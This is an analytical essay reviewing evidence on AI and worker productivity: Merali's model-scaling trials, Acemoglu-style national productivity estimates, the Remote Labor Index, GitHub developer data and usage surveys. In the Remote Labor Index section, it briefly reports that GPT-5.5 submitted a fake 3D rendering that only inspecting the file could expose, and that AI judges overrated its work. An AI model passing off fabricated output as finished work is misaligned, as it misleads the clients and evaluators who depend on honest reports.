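According to the abstract, gains were four times larger for lower-skilled workers. A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for the lower-skilled half and 4.9% for the higher-skilled half. If this held across professions, better models would narrow the productivity gap between higher- and lower-skilled workers, and perhaps the pay gap.

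Merali classed translators as "lower-skilled" if they took longer than the median time on the baseline text, and used the quality of that translation only as a minimum standard for taking part. A slow translator may therefore be a careful one, and a fast translator may be excellent or may have broken the rules by pasting the text into translation software.

Slower people also have more time to save. In the regression, a tenfold larger model saved the slow half about 90 seconds and the fast half about 21. Both percentages seem to come from dividing these savings by the same average time, about 427 seconds. But the coefficients imply that, with a typical model, the slow half took about 600 seconds and the fast half about 235, so the slow half saved about 15% of their own time and the fast half 9% or 10%.

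Larger models saved the slower half of translators over four times as many seconds as the faster half, but only around one and a half times as much in proportion to the time they had been taking. Even that difference is uncertain, because the faster half's gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trial doesn't show that larger models level out skill, since nearly any useful tool would save the most time for the people who had been taking the longest.

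### Consultants, analysts and managers

Translation suits language models unusually well because their output is already the finished product. Merali (2025) therefore repeated the experiment in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using thirteen models and a group without AI. Most participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience in their field, and screening removed about 90% of applicants.

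Each participant did one of three tasks written for their profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. One manager had to choose a steel supplier for a construction bid. Another had to use two International Monetary Fund reports to correct errors in a junior analyst's report on Greece, which a chatbot had apparently written. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if it scored at least 5 out of 7. Professionals from the same field graded the work.

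Access to any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The paper also reports a 146% increase in total earnings per minute, including bonuses, but that figure is much too high.

The 146% figure is too high partly because it compares a gain of $1.06 a minute with a base of $0.727. That base is the constant of a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it describes one reference task and not the whole unaided group. In the unadjusted regression, the constant is the group's actual average, $1.342 a minute, and the increase is 71%. Dividing the adjusted gain of $1.06 by that average gives 79%. The same correction reduces the gain in earnings without bonuses from 81.3% to about 50%.

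A second problem is that workers with AI were barely faster on average. Unaided workers took 1,600 seconds per task and those with AI took about 101 seconds less, a 6% reduction that chance could easily explain. Average pay per minute can still rise a lot because Merali calculates a rate for each worker and then averages the rates. Suppose two people each finish a $15 task in 30 minutes, earning $0.50 a minute. If one now takes 5 minutes and the other 55, their total time is still an hour, but the average rate rises to $1.64.

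In the trial, some people with AI probably finished very quickly, perhaps by submitting the model's answer with few changes, while others took as long as before or longer. The translators' earnings show the same pattern. A translator who won every bonus and took the average time with AI would have made about $0.53 a minute, yet the reported average is $1.18. Merali had preregistered earnings per minute as the preferred measure, so it was not picked afterwards for its flattering result. But an employer who pays by the hour cares about the total time a team needs. AI saved the translators almost a third of their time, and it improved the other professionals' work with no clear time saving.

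### Eight per cent a year

Merali reports that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. In the regression, Merali dates each model by the number of months since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and places the workers who had no model, about a third of the sample, at month zero. The slope therefore reflects both the difference between newer and older models and the difference between having a model and having none.

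The grades for analytical tasks show how misleading this can be. They rise by 0.032 points per month of model release date, or nearly 0.4 a year, but they could show this trend even if newer models were no better for the user than older ones. The gap between having a model and having none was 0.82 points, which gives the same slope when spread over 26 months. That gap alone could produce the trend if the average model in the trial came out about two years after ChatGPT. Some of the 8% may also come from the gap between having a model and having none, rather than from improvement between models.

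The estimate for training compute doesn't have this flaw, because it uses only the 316 people who had a model. It is a 6.3% reduction in time per tenfold increase (strictly, the coefficient converts to 5.9%), with a p-value of about 0.31. Put on the same logarithmic scale, the results of the two trials look like this:

| Effect of ten times more compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
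|---|---|---|
| Change in time | 9% less | 6% less |
| 95% interval for time | 15% less to 2% less | 16% less to 6% more |
| Change in grade, out of 7 | 0.25 higher | 0.03 lower on analytical tasks, 0.02 lower on tool-using tasks |

The estimates for time are compatible, and it is reasonable to guess that larger models save professionals a few per cent per tenfold increase. The second trial can't confirm this alone, because its 316 participants were spread over thirteen models, leaving about 24 users per model, and they were doing nine different tasks. Merali still calls the economic scaling laws robust, which is fair for translation but not for the other three professions.

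### How much came from compute?

Merali also divides the yearly gain between two causes. One is training compute. The other is better algorithms, meaning everything that makes a model more useful without more compute, including better training data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each month of progress reduces the logarithm of time by 0.0069, so a year reduces it by about 0.083.
2. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year, and a tenfold increase reduces the logarithm by 0.0608, so growth in compute accounts for log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 = 0.048.
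3. The remaining 0.035 goes to algorithms.

The result is reported as 56% compute and 44% algorithms in the abstract, but as 58% and 42% in the discussion, which matches the figures above. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty in step 2. Compute's share ranges from below zero to well over 100% across the 95% interval of the compute estimate. Without the adjustment for profession and task, compute's share falls to 44%, and algorithms become the larger cause.

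The method also has two opposing biases. Step 1 includes the workers without AI at month zero, which probably inflates the total and therefore the remainder attributed to algorithms. Step 2 leaves out the release date, so if larger models were usually newer, it attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. The published tables are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

A year later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was much more definite, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan was also the lead author of the best-known early paper on scaling laws, so he is unlikely to overlook compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically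 been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also said that outsiders' estimates were too high, but added that compute remains an important foundation for research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the largest model in the translation trial. Someone who replaced it with 3.7 Sonnet would have had a better assistant, but a chart based on pretraining compute could have left out most of the reason.

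This makes compute's lead less likely but does not refute the 56%, because Kaplan was describing what models can do and Merali was measuring how long people take when they use them. Kaplan's disclosure about compute also concerns models from 2026, which neither trial included.

Systematic errors in the public estimates would have little effect on the result. If every estimate were double the true value, all the points would move the same distance along the logarithmic axis and the slope would stay the same. If the estimates exaggerated how fast compute grew, the measured effect of a tenfold increase would be too small, but the growth rate in step 2 would be too large, and the two errors would roughly cancel. Random errors matter more because they flatten the slope and so understate the role of compute. Compute's true share would then be higher than estimated, and further from Kaplan's view.

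Other attempts to measure algorithmic progress have not produced a reliable number either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Much of what is called algorithmic progress may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so this may not hold for frontier models. But if it does, much of Merali's 44% comes from better selection and cleaning of text.

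If compute drives most of the gains, a shortage of chips or money would slow them, and forecasters could predict them from investment plans. If algorithms do, the gains could continue without larger training runs. The trial is too small to show which is true, and Kaplan's inside knowledge is better evidence than the 56/44 split.

### Better models, same grades

The trials' results on quality seem to conflict. Translators with larger models got higher grades, while the consultants, analysts and managers did about equally well whichever model they had.

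Merali looked into this by having the models do the analytical tasks alone, with the same grading. The models' grades rose by about half a point per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. Unaided people averaged 3.52, and people with a model averaged about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong. People working with a model therefore did better than the weak models alone, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but worse than the strong models alone, which scored between 5 and 6.

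Merali concludes that people pulled good answers down towards their own level, and suggests that they were aiming for a fixed standard instead of the best possible result. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the incentives well. A grade of 5 doubled the pay, so many participants with a strong model could have earned another $15 by submitting its answer untouched, and anyone who wanted the money for little effort should have done so. It seems more likely that they couldn't tell how good the model's answer was, or never got a complete one. Participants rated their use of the model at only 3.6 out of 5, and someone who asks it to polish two paragraphs won't receive the full answer that graders saw in the AI-only test.

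The Boston consultants made the opposite mistake when they accepted GPT-4's wrong conclusion about the business case. Both mistakes come from not knowing when to trust the model, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily prevent either one.

The problem may not have affected translation because the output is easier to judge. A professional who reads a fluent, accurate paragraph in her own language can see that it needs few changes. A memo about a public relations crisis has no original to compare it with, and people may rewrite it just because they would have worded it differently.

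The conflict between the results may also be smaller than it looks. The interval for the assisted workers on analytical tasks runs from a loss of about 0.33 points per tenfold increase to a gain of 0.27, which just includes the translators' gain of 0.25. The data show a real gap between models working alone and people working with them, but don't show that better models had no effect on the quality of assisted work.

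### Short tasks and online recruits

Both trials used short, self-contained tasks, which took the translators ten minutes and the others 26. Ordinary projects take days and involve colleagues, interruptions and clients who change their minds. A model might help less on these projects because it lacks the context, or more because they include a lot of routine writing.

The participants were also unusual in that they looked for paid tasks online, and the translators had to agree to let the researcher monitor their use of AI. On average, the translators rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 out of 5. A firm whose staff had never used such tools could see smaller gains at first and larger ones after some practice.

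These problems are common. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. The median experiment they discussed had 110 participants, and most recruited whoever was convenient to reach. Both of Merali's experiments had more participants than that in total, but not per model. The interviewees also worried that models change during a study and that users become more skilled between studies. Merali's design handles the second problem quite well, because people in the same pool used old and new models at about the same time.

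Contamination, another concern of Paskov and colleagues, is harder to rule out because people working at home can open a different chatbot in another tab. The custom website in the second trial recorded how they used the assigned model, and a supervised practice round checked that they followed the instructions, but neither could show what else was on the screen. People with no model or a poor one had the most reason to cheat. If enough of them did, they would have narrowed the gap with people using strong models, which would have flattened the slopes for time and quality. This could be another reason grades were the same for every model.

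The narrow range of models also limits the results. In the translation trial, compute varied by just over two orders of magnitude, slightly more than the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Merali acknowledges this, but the national productivity estimates of 6.9% and 20% still depend on extrapolating the trends years beyond the models tested.

### Tasks that needed tools

Merali classed five of the nine tasks as analytical, such as interpreting the results of a website test. The other four required people to work with outside documents or software, such as extracting figures from reports of over 100 pages or drawing a project chart in a spreadsheet. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on the other four. The smaller gain is not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains has a p-value of 0.043.

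The paper describes the tool-using tasks as "agentic" and suggests that they are more resistant to automation. The label is confusing because the worker acted as the agent. The models had a text-only chat window and, for the most part, no tools. They couldn't open the reports or the spreadsheet, so the worker had to find the relevant pages, copy the text and build the chart by hand. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this design may underestimate current AI on these tasks.

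The evidence that newer models improve more slowly at tool-using tasks than at analytical ones is also weak. In the main regression, the yearly reduction in time is about 10.7% for analytical tasks and 4.8% for tool-using ones. But adjusting for participants' backgrounds makes the two monthly slopes nearly the same, at 0.0092 and 0.0084. Among participants who had a model, extra compute saved at least as much time on tool-using tasks as on analytical ones, though neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

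Agents with real tools now do far more than the trial would suggest. The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects are much longer than Merali's tasks. The median project takes a human professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the center.

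| Date | Best agent's score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

Claude Fable 5 achieved the first score in July, two months before Merali's second paper, so agents with tools were not much use on such projects then either. Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2's November score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July round, the testers gave agents 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and software for operating a computer, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). They also had a second agent play a demanding client, which opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for revision. They set a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5, because its prices were higher, and $50 for the other models. Merali's participants had no comparable setup.

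Human evaluation was essential. When the testers tried AI judges instead, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry.

The index still differs from the trial in that it measures what an AI can do without a human, while the trial measures how much a person gains from having the AI. An agent that completes 41% of projects alone could save a freelancer a great deal of work, but only if she can tell which projects those are. Otherwise, she has to check everything, which may take as long as Merali's participants spent on their rewrites.

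There are also reasons not to treat the score as a share of jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not mean that AI can take over whole professions. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

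Merali's tool-using tasks therefore mostly measured how much people were held back by a model that couldn't open a file. A trial that gave the same managers an agent able to read the reports and draw the chart would be a much better guide to the next few years, especially if it also recorded how long they spent checking the result.

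## From faster tasks to national productivity

Merali used the results of both trials to estimate productivity gains for the whole United States. In the translation paper, Merali calculates that AI could raise American productivity by at least 6.9% over ten years, and in the second paper, by about 20%. Both calculations use a framework from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which the economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu used nearly the same formula and estimated a gain of only about 0.7%.

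The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, which concerns total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When an activity becomes cheaper, this productivity rises by roughly the activity's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage fall in its cost. If road freight were 2% of all costs and became 10% cheaper, the country could produce about 0.2% more with the same workers and machines.

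For AI, the product has four factors:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

The last factor is there because tasks also use equipment and buildings, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali, translation paper | Merali, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 100% | 100% |
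| Labour cost saved | 27% | 61.2% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.9% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's figure of 0.71% is total growth over a decade, though it is easy to misread as annual. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the working paper, points out that this is only 0.07% a year. The blogger would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. At that rate, productivity would rise by about 7% in ten years, almost exactly Merali's first estimate.

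### Where the tenfold difference comes from

In the translation paper, Merali changed two of Acemoglu's four factors. Raising the share worth automating from 23% to 100% multiplies the result by 4.3 and would alone have given 3.1%. Raising the labour saving from 27% to 61.2% multiplies the result by 2.3 and would alone have given 1.6%.

The assumption about costs therefore matters more than the scaling law, although the abstract attributes the 6.9% to continued model scaling. Part of the second change comes from models that already existed, since Merali first raises the labour saving to 40.2% to reflect the best models of 2024. If AI had stopped improving then, the formula would still give 4.6%, so future scaling contributes only about a third of the estimate.

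Merali had good reason to reject the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to install cameras before it can automate anything. In the translation trial, running the models for nearly 1,400 tasks cost less than a dollar. Merali also cites a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that found the price of a fixed level of performance had recently been falling tenfold a year.

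But these figures cover only the cost of running the model. A company may also have to connect the AI to its records, train its staff, check the output and pay for mistakes. Running costs matter too, now that agents can work on a task for hours. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the 1,719 people in McKinsey's survey said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. The true share worth automating is probably well above 23% and below 100%. If it were 50%, Merali's first estimate would be 3.5%.

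### Applying translation's ratio to other work

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two early results. Call centre workers resolved 14% more enquiries per hour with an AI assistant, and professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT. Merali estimates that the models in these studies were trained with about 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and asks what the results would be with larger models.

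Merali uses the translation trial to convert gains measured with smaller models into estimates for 2024 models. According to Merali's regression, a model the size of the call centre assistant gives translators 54.9% of the gain they get from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the trial, and one the size of ChatGPT gives them 72.8%. Merali therefore divides the 14% call centre gain by 0.549 to get 25.5%, and the 40% ChatGPT gain by 0.728 to get 54.9%. The average of the two is the 40.2% for 2024 models. The same method gives 39.1% and 84.4% for a model trained with 10³⁰ operations. Merali reports their average as 61.2%, but it is 61.75%, which would raise the national estimate to 7.0%.

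This requires the ratio between the gains from small and large models to be the same for every task, though the size of the gains can differ. Merali expects this assumption to understate the gains in other tasks, because translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI and small models already help with it a lot. That is plausible for work that early models could barely do.

The method fails for work that early models already sped up, because the projected saving can exceed 100%. If a model of ChatGPT's size halved the time for a task, the projected saving with a 10³⁰ model would be about 105%. The 55.8% saving in the 2022 Copilot trial would become at least 118%. Even the 84.4% saving projected for writing is optimistic, since it means finishing in less than a sixth of the original time, including reading the instructions and checking the text.

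The second trial can't test the ratio because its average time saving was too small and uncertain to divide by. Merali uses a different method in the second paper.

### Would models reach 10³⁰ operations by 2030?

Merali calls the 10³⁰ projection conservative and attributes it to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, one fifth as large, will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI also stresses that developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, because the gains depend on the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, the smaller figure lowers the national estimate from 6.9% to about 6.6%.

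Compute is less certain to keep growing so fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider it an open question whether growth can continue at current rates through 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that it can, but names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and would need to increase that number more than 10,000-fold in four years.

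Slower growth in compute wouldn't necessarily mean smaller economic gains. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects that progress may accelerate even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. A forecast based on compute alone would leave out this possible acceleration.

### How the estimate rose to 20%

The second paper leaves out the 10³⁰ projection and extrapolates through time. Merali starts with the 81.3% increase in base earnings per minute among professionals who had any model, and then assumes that task time falls by 8% a year for five years:

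1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

Merali enters this 175.1% in the formula as the labour saving. But it is an increase in output per minute, while the labour saving in the formula is a reduction in cost, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.751 times as much per minute needs 36.4% of the original time for the same work, a saving of 63.6%. The product is then 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57, or 7.2%.

Most of the apparent jump from 6.9% to 20% therefore comes from a change of units. Acemoglu's 27% contains the same mix-up, because the call centre result is also a gain in output. It makes little difference there, since resolving 14% more enquiries per hour reduces the cost of each by 12.3%.

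Someone could defend a figure above 7.2%, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. When something becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it, and the economy gains more than the old cost share would suggest. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch from one thing to another when prices change. It is zero if they always use things in fixed proportions, and one if they keep spending the same share of their money on each.

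In the standard formula with a constant elasticity, raising productivity 2.751-fold in 11.3% of the economy (19.9% × 57%) gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

Merali's 20% is thus correct for an economy that shifts very readily towards whatever AI makes cheaper. Merali gives no evidence for such a high elasticity.

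The starting point is also too high. Replacing the 81.3% with the more accurate 50% in the corrected formula gives a national gain of 6.4%. Using the 6% cut in average task time instead gives 4.3%, though this ignores that people with AI got better grades. The 8% yearly improvement is probably inflated too.

Merali's estimate is lower because it uses the productivity boost at year five as an average for the decade, although growth over ten years normally means the change from the first year to the last. By year ten, the boost would exceed 300%. Converted to a cost saving, that gives a national gain of 8.6%, if companies have adopted the models everywhere they help by then. Some of the gain had already happened by 2025, because the calculation starts from workers with no AI.

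Merali's trials therefore support a single-digit figure, and only if the savings on individual tasks are not lost elsewhere in production.

### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to check this, because developers record nearly every step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combines their public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete assigned tasks on their own.

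The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with people who hadn't adopted it in the same week would have been less useful, since many of them may have been using other AI tools privately. With all three generations of tools, output compared with no AI was:

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
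|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Making 2.8 times as many commits corresponds to a 64% labour saving per commit, the same as the corrected figure behind Merali's 20%. These developers had already reached the task-level gain that Merali projects for the middle of the decade. Yet they released only 30% more software, a saving of 23% per release. With that saving, Merali's formula gives a national gain of 2.6%.

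That number is only an illustration, since one release can contain much more than another. The finding doesn't contradict Hulten's theorem, which, properly applied, limits the saving on commits to the part of the cost that goes into producing them. Applying a saving measured on one step to a whole job would be a mistake.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a stage of production that initially depends equally on both, this elasticity implies that doubling the AI-made input raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Raising output much further requires speeding up the human work or having AI do it too.

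This elasticity describes stages within software production, so it can't simply replace the one for the whole economy. But it is far from the value of 2 that would justify Merali's figure.

The extra software also attracted few additional users. The researchers looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. More of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

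The study was not a randomized trial, and people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of coding to do. The researchers found no sign of this in developers' activity before adoption, and they also checked their method on tools without AI. A bigger problem is that the study largely misses software that companies build for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. That software may save money without appearing in an app store.

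### Why company profits have barely moved

In the same survey, 80% of respondents who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant.

The 37% figure stayed flat even though the share of organisations scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in the same year. If gains on individual tasks directly raised profits, more companies should have noticed an effect as use grew. But both figures rely on respondents' own impressions, and participants in the Copilot trial and other experiments have misjudged how much AI changed their speed.

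Profit is also an imperfect measure of productivity. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition may force them all to charge less. Clients would gain and the economy would be more productive, but the firms' profits might not change. Workers may also keep some of the benefit by taking more breaks or doing the same work more carefully. The survey measures the share of companies that see an effect, so that share could stay at 37% while the effect at those companies doubled. The survey is decent evidence against very rapid gains across most companies by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the decade as a whole.

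### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% may be too high. The early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no agreed right answer. Allowing for these harder tasks, he expects a gain of less than 0.55% over ten years.

This was a reasonable concern in 2024, and the small gains on tool-using tasks in Merali's second trial are consistent with it. But Acemoglu's inputs come from a call centre assistant built on a model from 2020 or 2021 and an early version of ChatGPT. The best agents of late 2026 can do about two fifths of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects on their own. A ten-year forecast that treats the first tools as typical is almost certainly too low.

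The 19.9% share of exposed tasks is out of date for the same reason. It comes from a 2023 study, and Merali keeps it fixed while the models improve enormously. If the translation paper's other inputs stayed the same, every additional ten percentage points of exposure would add 3.5 points to the national gain. The share also depends on how researchers define exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

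The most serious objection to Acemoglu concerns effects that his formula was never designed to measure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the paper for claiming to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects while excluding the most important channels. Merali's estimates have the same gap, because they assume that the tasks in the economy stay the same and that technology otherwise advances at its usual pace.

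Merali acknowledges this and suggests that the estimates may therefore be lower bounds. That would follow only if the other assumptions were cautious, but two of them are generous. Merali assumes that every exposed task is worth automating and that savings on tasks carry through in full to final output.

Still, faster research could matter more than everything in the formula. If AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point by speeding up science and engineering, productivity would be about 5% higher after ten years, and the gap would keep growing. Merali's evidence for this is thin. The translation paper cites a study of materials discovery and AI's success in predicting protein structures, but MIT later said it had no confidence in the materials study's data. Merali's two trials didn't include scientific research, so they can't show how large this effect might be.

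## Surveys, interviews and databases of everyday use

Any estimate of national gains depends on how many people use AI and for which tasks, and trials don't measure either. Open Philanthropy funded two projects that tried to find out. David Moss and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that also runs polls, interviewed and surveyed users. A team at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, collected tens of thousands of public descriptions of LLM use. Both groups published their results in 2025 and thanked Open Philanthropy for the funding.

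### Nineteen power users

Moss's team first interviewed 19 people who considered themselves power users, between April and July 2024. According to Rethink Priorities' *LLM use in the workplace*, the team found most of them through a data science group in the Netherlands and on technology forums, where they had discussed how they used LLMs. The team turned away people whose uses sounded generic, such as asking GPT to answer an email. Twelve of the 19 worked in data science, engineering or AI consulting, and only three were women.

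The team mainly wanted to learn what to ask in its later surveys, and a small sample does that fairly well, though this one would be very poor for estimating how common anything is. If one power user in ten does something, the chance that none of 19 randomly picked users does it is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The real risk of missing a use was higher for uses common in other jobs, because people from the same few forums resemble each other.

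Most of the uses were ordinary, such as searching, summarising, writing and fixing code. The most elaborate was a system for an insurer that gets a surge of calls after severe weather. One model transcribed each call as it happened, and GPT-4 found the relevant passages of the customer's policy and showed the agent where to check them. The developer thought the length of calls might have fallen from about ten minutes to a couple of minutes.

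The interviews also revealed problems that a questionnaire could easily miss. One man had moved into a cybersecurity role after a reorganisation and relied almost entirely on Google's Gemini. He used it to decide what evidence of compliance to request from other teams and to judge whether that evidence was good enough. In a survey, he would probably have rated the model extremely useful, though his employer might have disagreed.

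Another interviewee got little of use from GPT about half the time, but kept trying it first because she lost so little when it failed. Estimates of the benefits varied widely. A programmer at a trading firm thought LLMs might let the firm hire 48 programmers instead of 50, while another man said his colleagues were finishing some tasks in two or three days instead of four or five weeks. Nineteen interviews are too few to show which is more typical.

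### How many Americans had used an LLM?

The team then surveyed 1,370 American adults online in November 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* reports that 47% had ever used an LLM and 40% had used ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy had asked for random sampling, but these participants came from online panels that people choose to join. The team tried to correct for this with multilevel regression and poststratification, which has three steps:

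1. Fit a model that predicts whether someone has used an LLM from characteristics such as age, sex, education, income, state and party.
2. Use the model to predict the share of users for every combination of these characteristics.
3. Average the predictions, giving each combination a weight equal to its share of the population.

The third step reduces the influence of graduates if the panels contain too many of them. But the method assumes that panel members resemble other people with the same characteristics. A retired teacher in Ohio who takes surveys online is probably more comfortable with new software than one who doesn't, even if they match on everything in the model.

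The team knew about this problem because having too many Reddit users had badly biased one of its earlier samples. This time it recruited people so that their use of Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and TikTok roughly matched the national population's. It also used the same method to estimate presidential approval and got a result close to other polls. This check is only mildly reassuring, because people's interest in technology probably affects whether they join an online panel much more than their views of the president do.

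A better check comes from Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, a survey of 5,123 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Together with two earlier Pew results that Rethink Priorities cites, it gives this series:

| Date | Sample | Had ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Random | 18% |
| February 2024 | Random | 23% |
| November 2024 | Online panels, adjusted | 40% |
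| February to March 2025 | Random | 34% |

A straight line between the last two random samples gives about 31% for November 2024, so the online survey's 40% was probably around nine points too high. The survey couldn't reach people without internet access, but this explains little of the error. If they were 5% of adults and none had tried ChatGPT, including them would lower the figure only to 38%. Most of the error probably came from online panels attracting people who like trying new technology.

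Web traffic also casts doubt on the survey's figures for regular use. About 29% of adults reported using LLMs for at least an hour in a typical week, but the team estimated from traffic data that only about 15% of adults had visited ChatGPT's website at any point in October 2024. Apps and other LLMs account for some of the gap, but people may also have overestimated their use.

### What people said they used it for

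The third report, *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*, covers people with a background in software or programming. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 of them between January and March 2025, using Prolific and a similar site called Connect, and found that 91% had used an LLM for work.

That figure is weak evidence about tech workers in general. One of the skills the team selected for on Connect was engineering generative AI, and someone who builds these systems has almost certainly used one. The team called the sample a convenience sample, and had no reliable profile of the country's tech workers to adjust it to. Yet half of the respondents used LLMs for no more than two hours in a typical working week, and another 11% generally didn't use them for work at all. The sample's likely bias towards enthusiasts makes this finding of limited use more convincing.

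The two surveys asked users about the same kinds of task:

| Use | Users in the general public | Tech workers using LLMs for work |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 61% | 72% |
| Explanation | 42% | 56% |
| Writing | 40% | 56% |
| Data analysis | 17% | 45% |
| Task automation | 11% | 24% |

Even among the tech workers, fewer people used LLMs for coding (51%) than for looking things up. The figures for automation are too high. When the team asked for details, one member of the public described telling Siri to turn on the lights, and many tech workers gave examples like writing an email or summarising a document.

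In both surveys, most people who used LLMs for a task rated them very or extremely useful for it, and this held for every task listed. But someone who tried an LLM for data analysis and got nonsense would probably have stopped using it for that, and so wouldn't have rated it. The ratings show that continuing users were satisfied, but they don't show that a new user would be.

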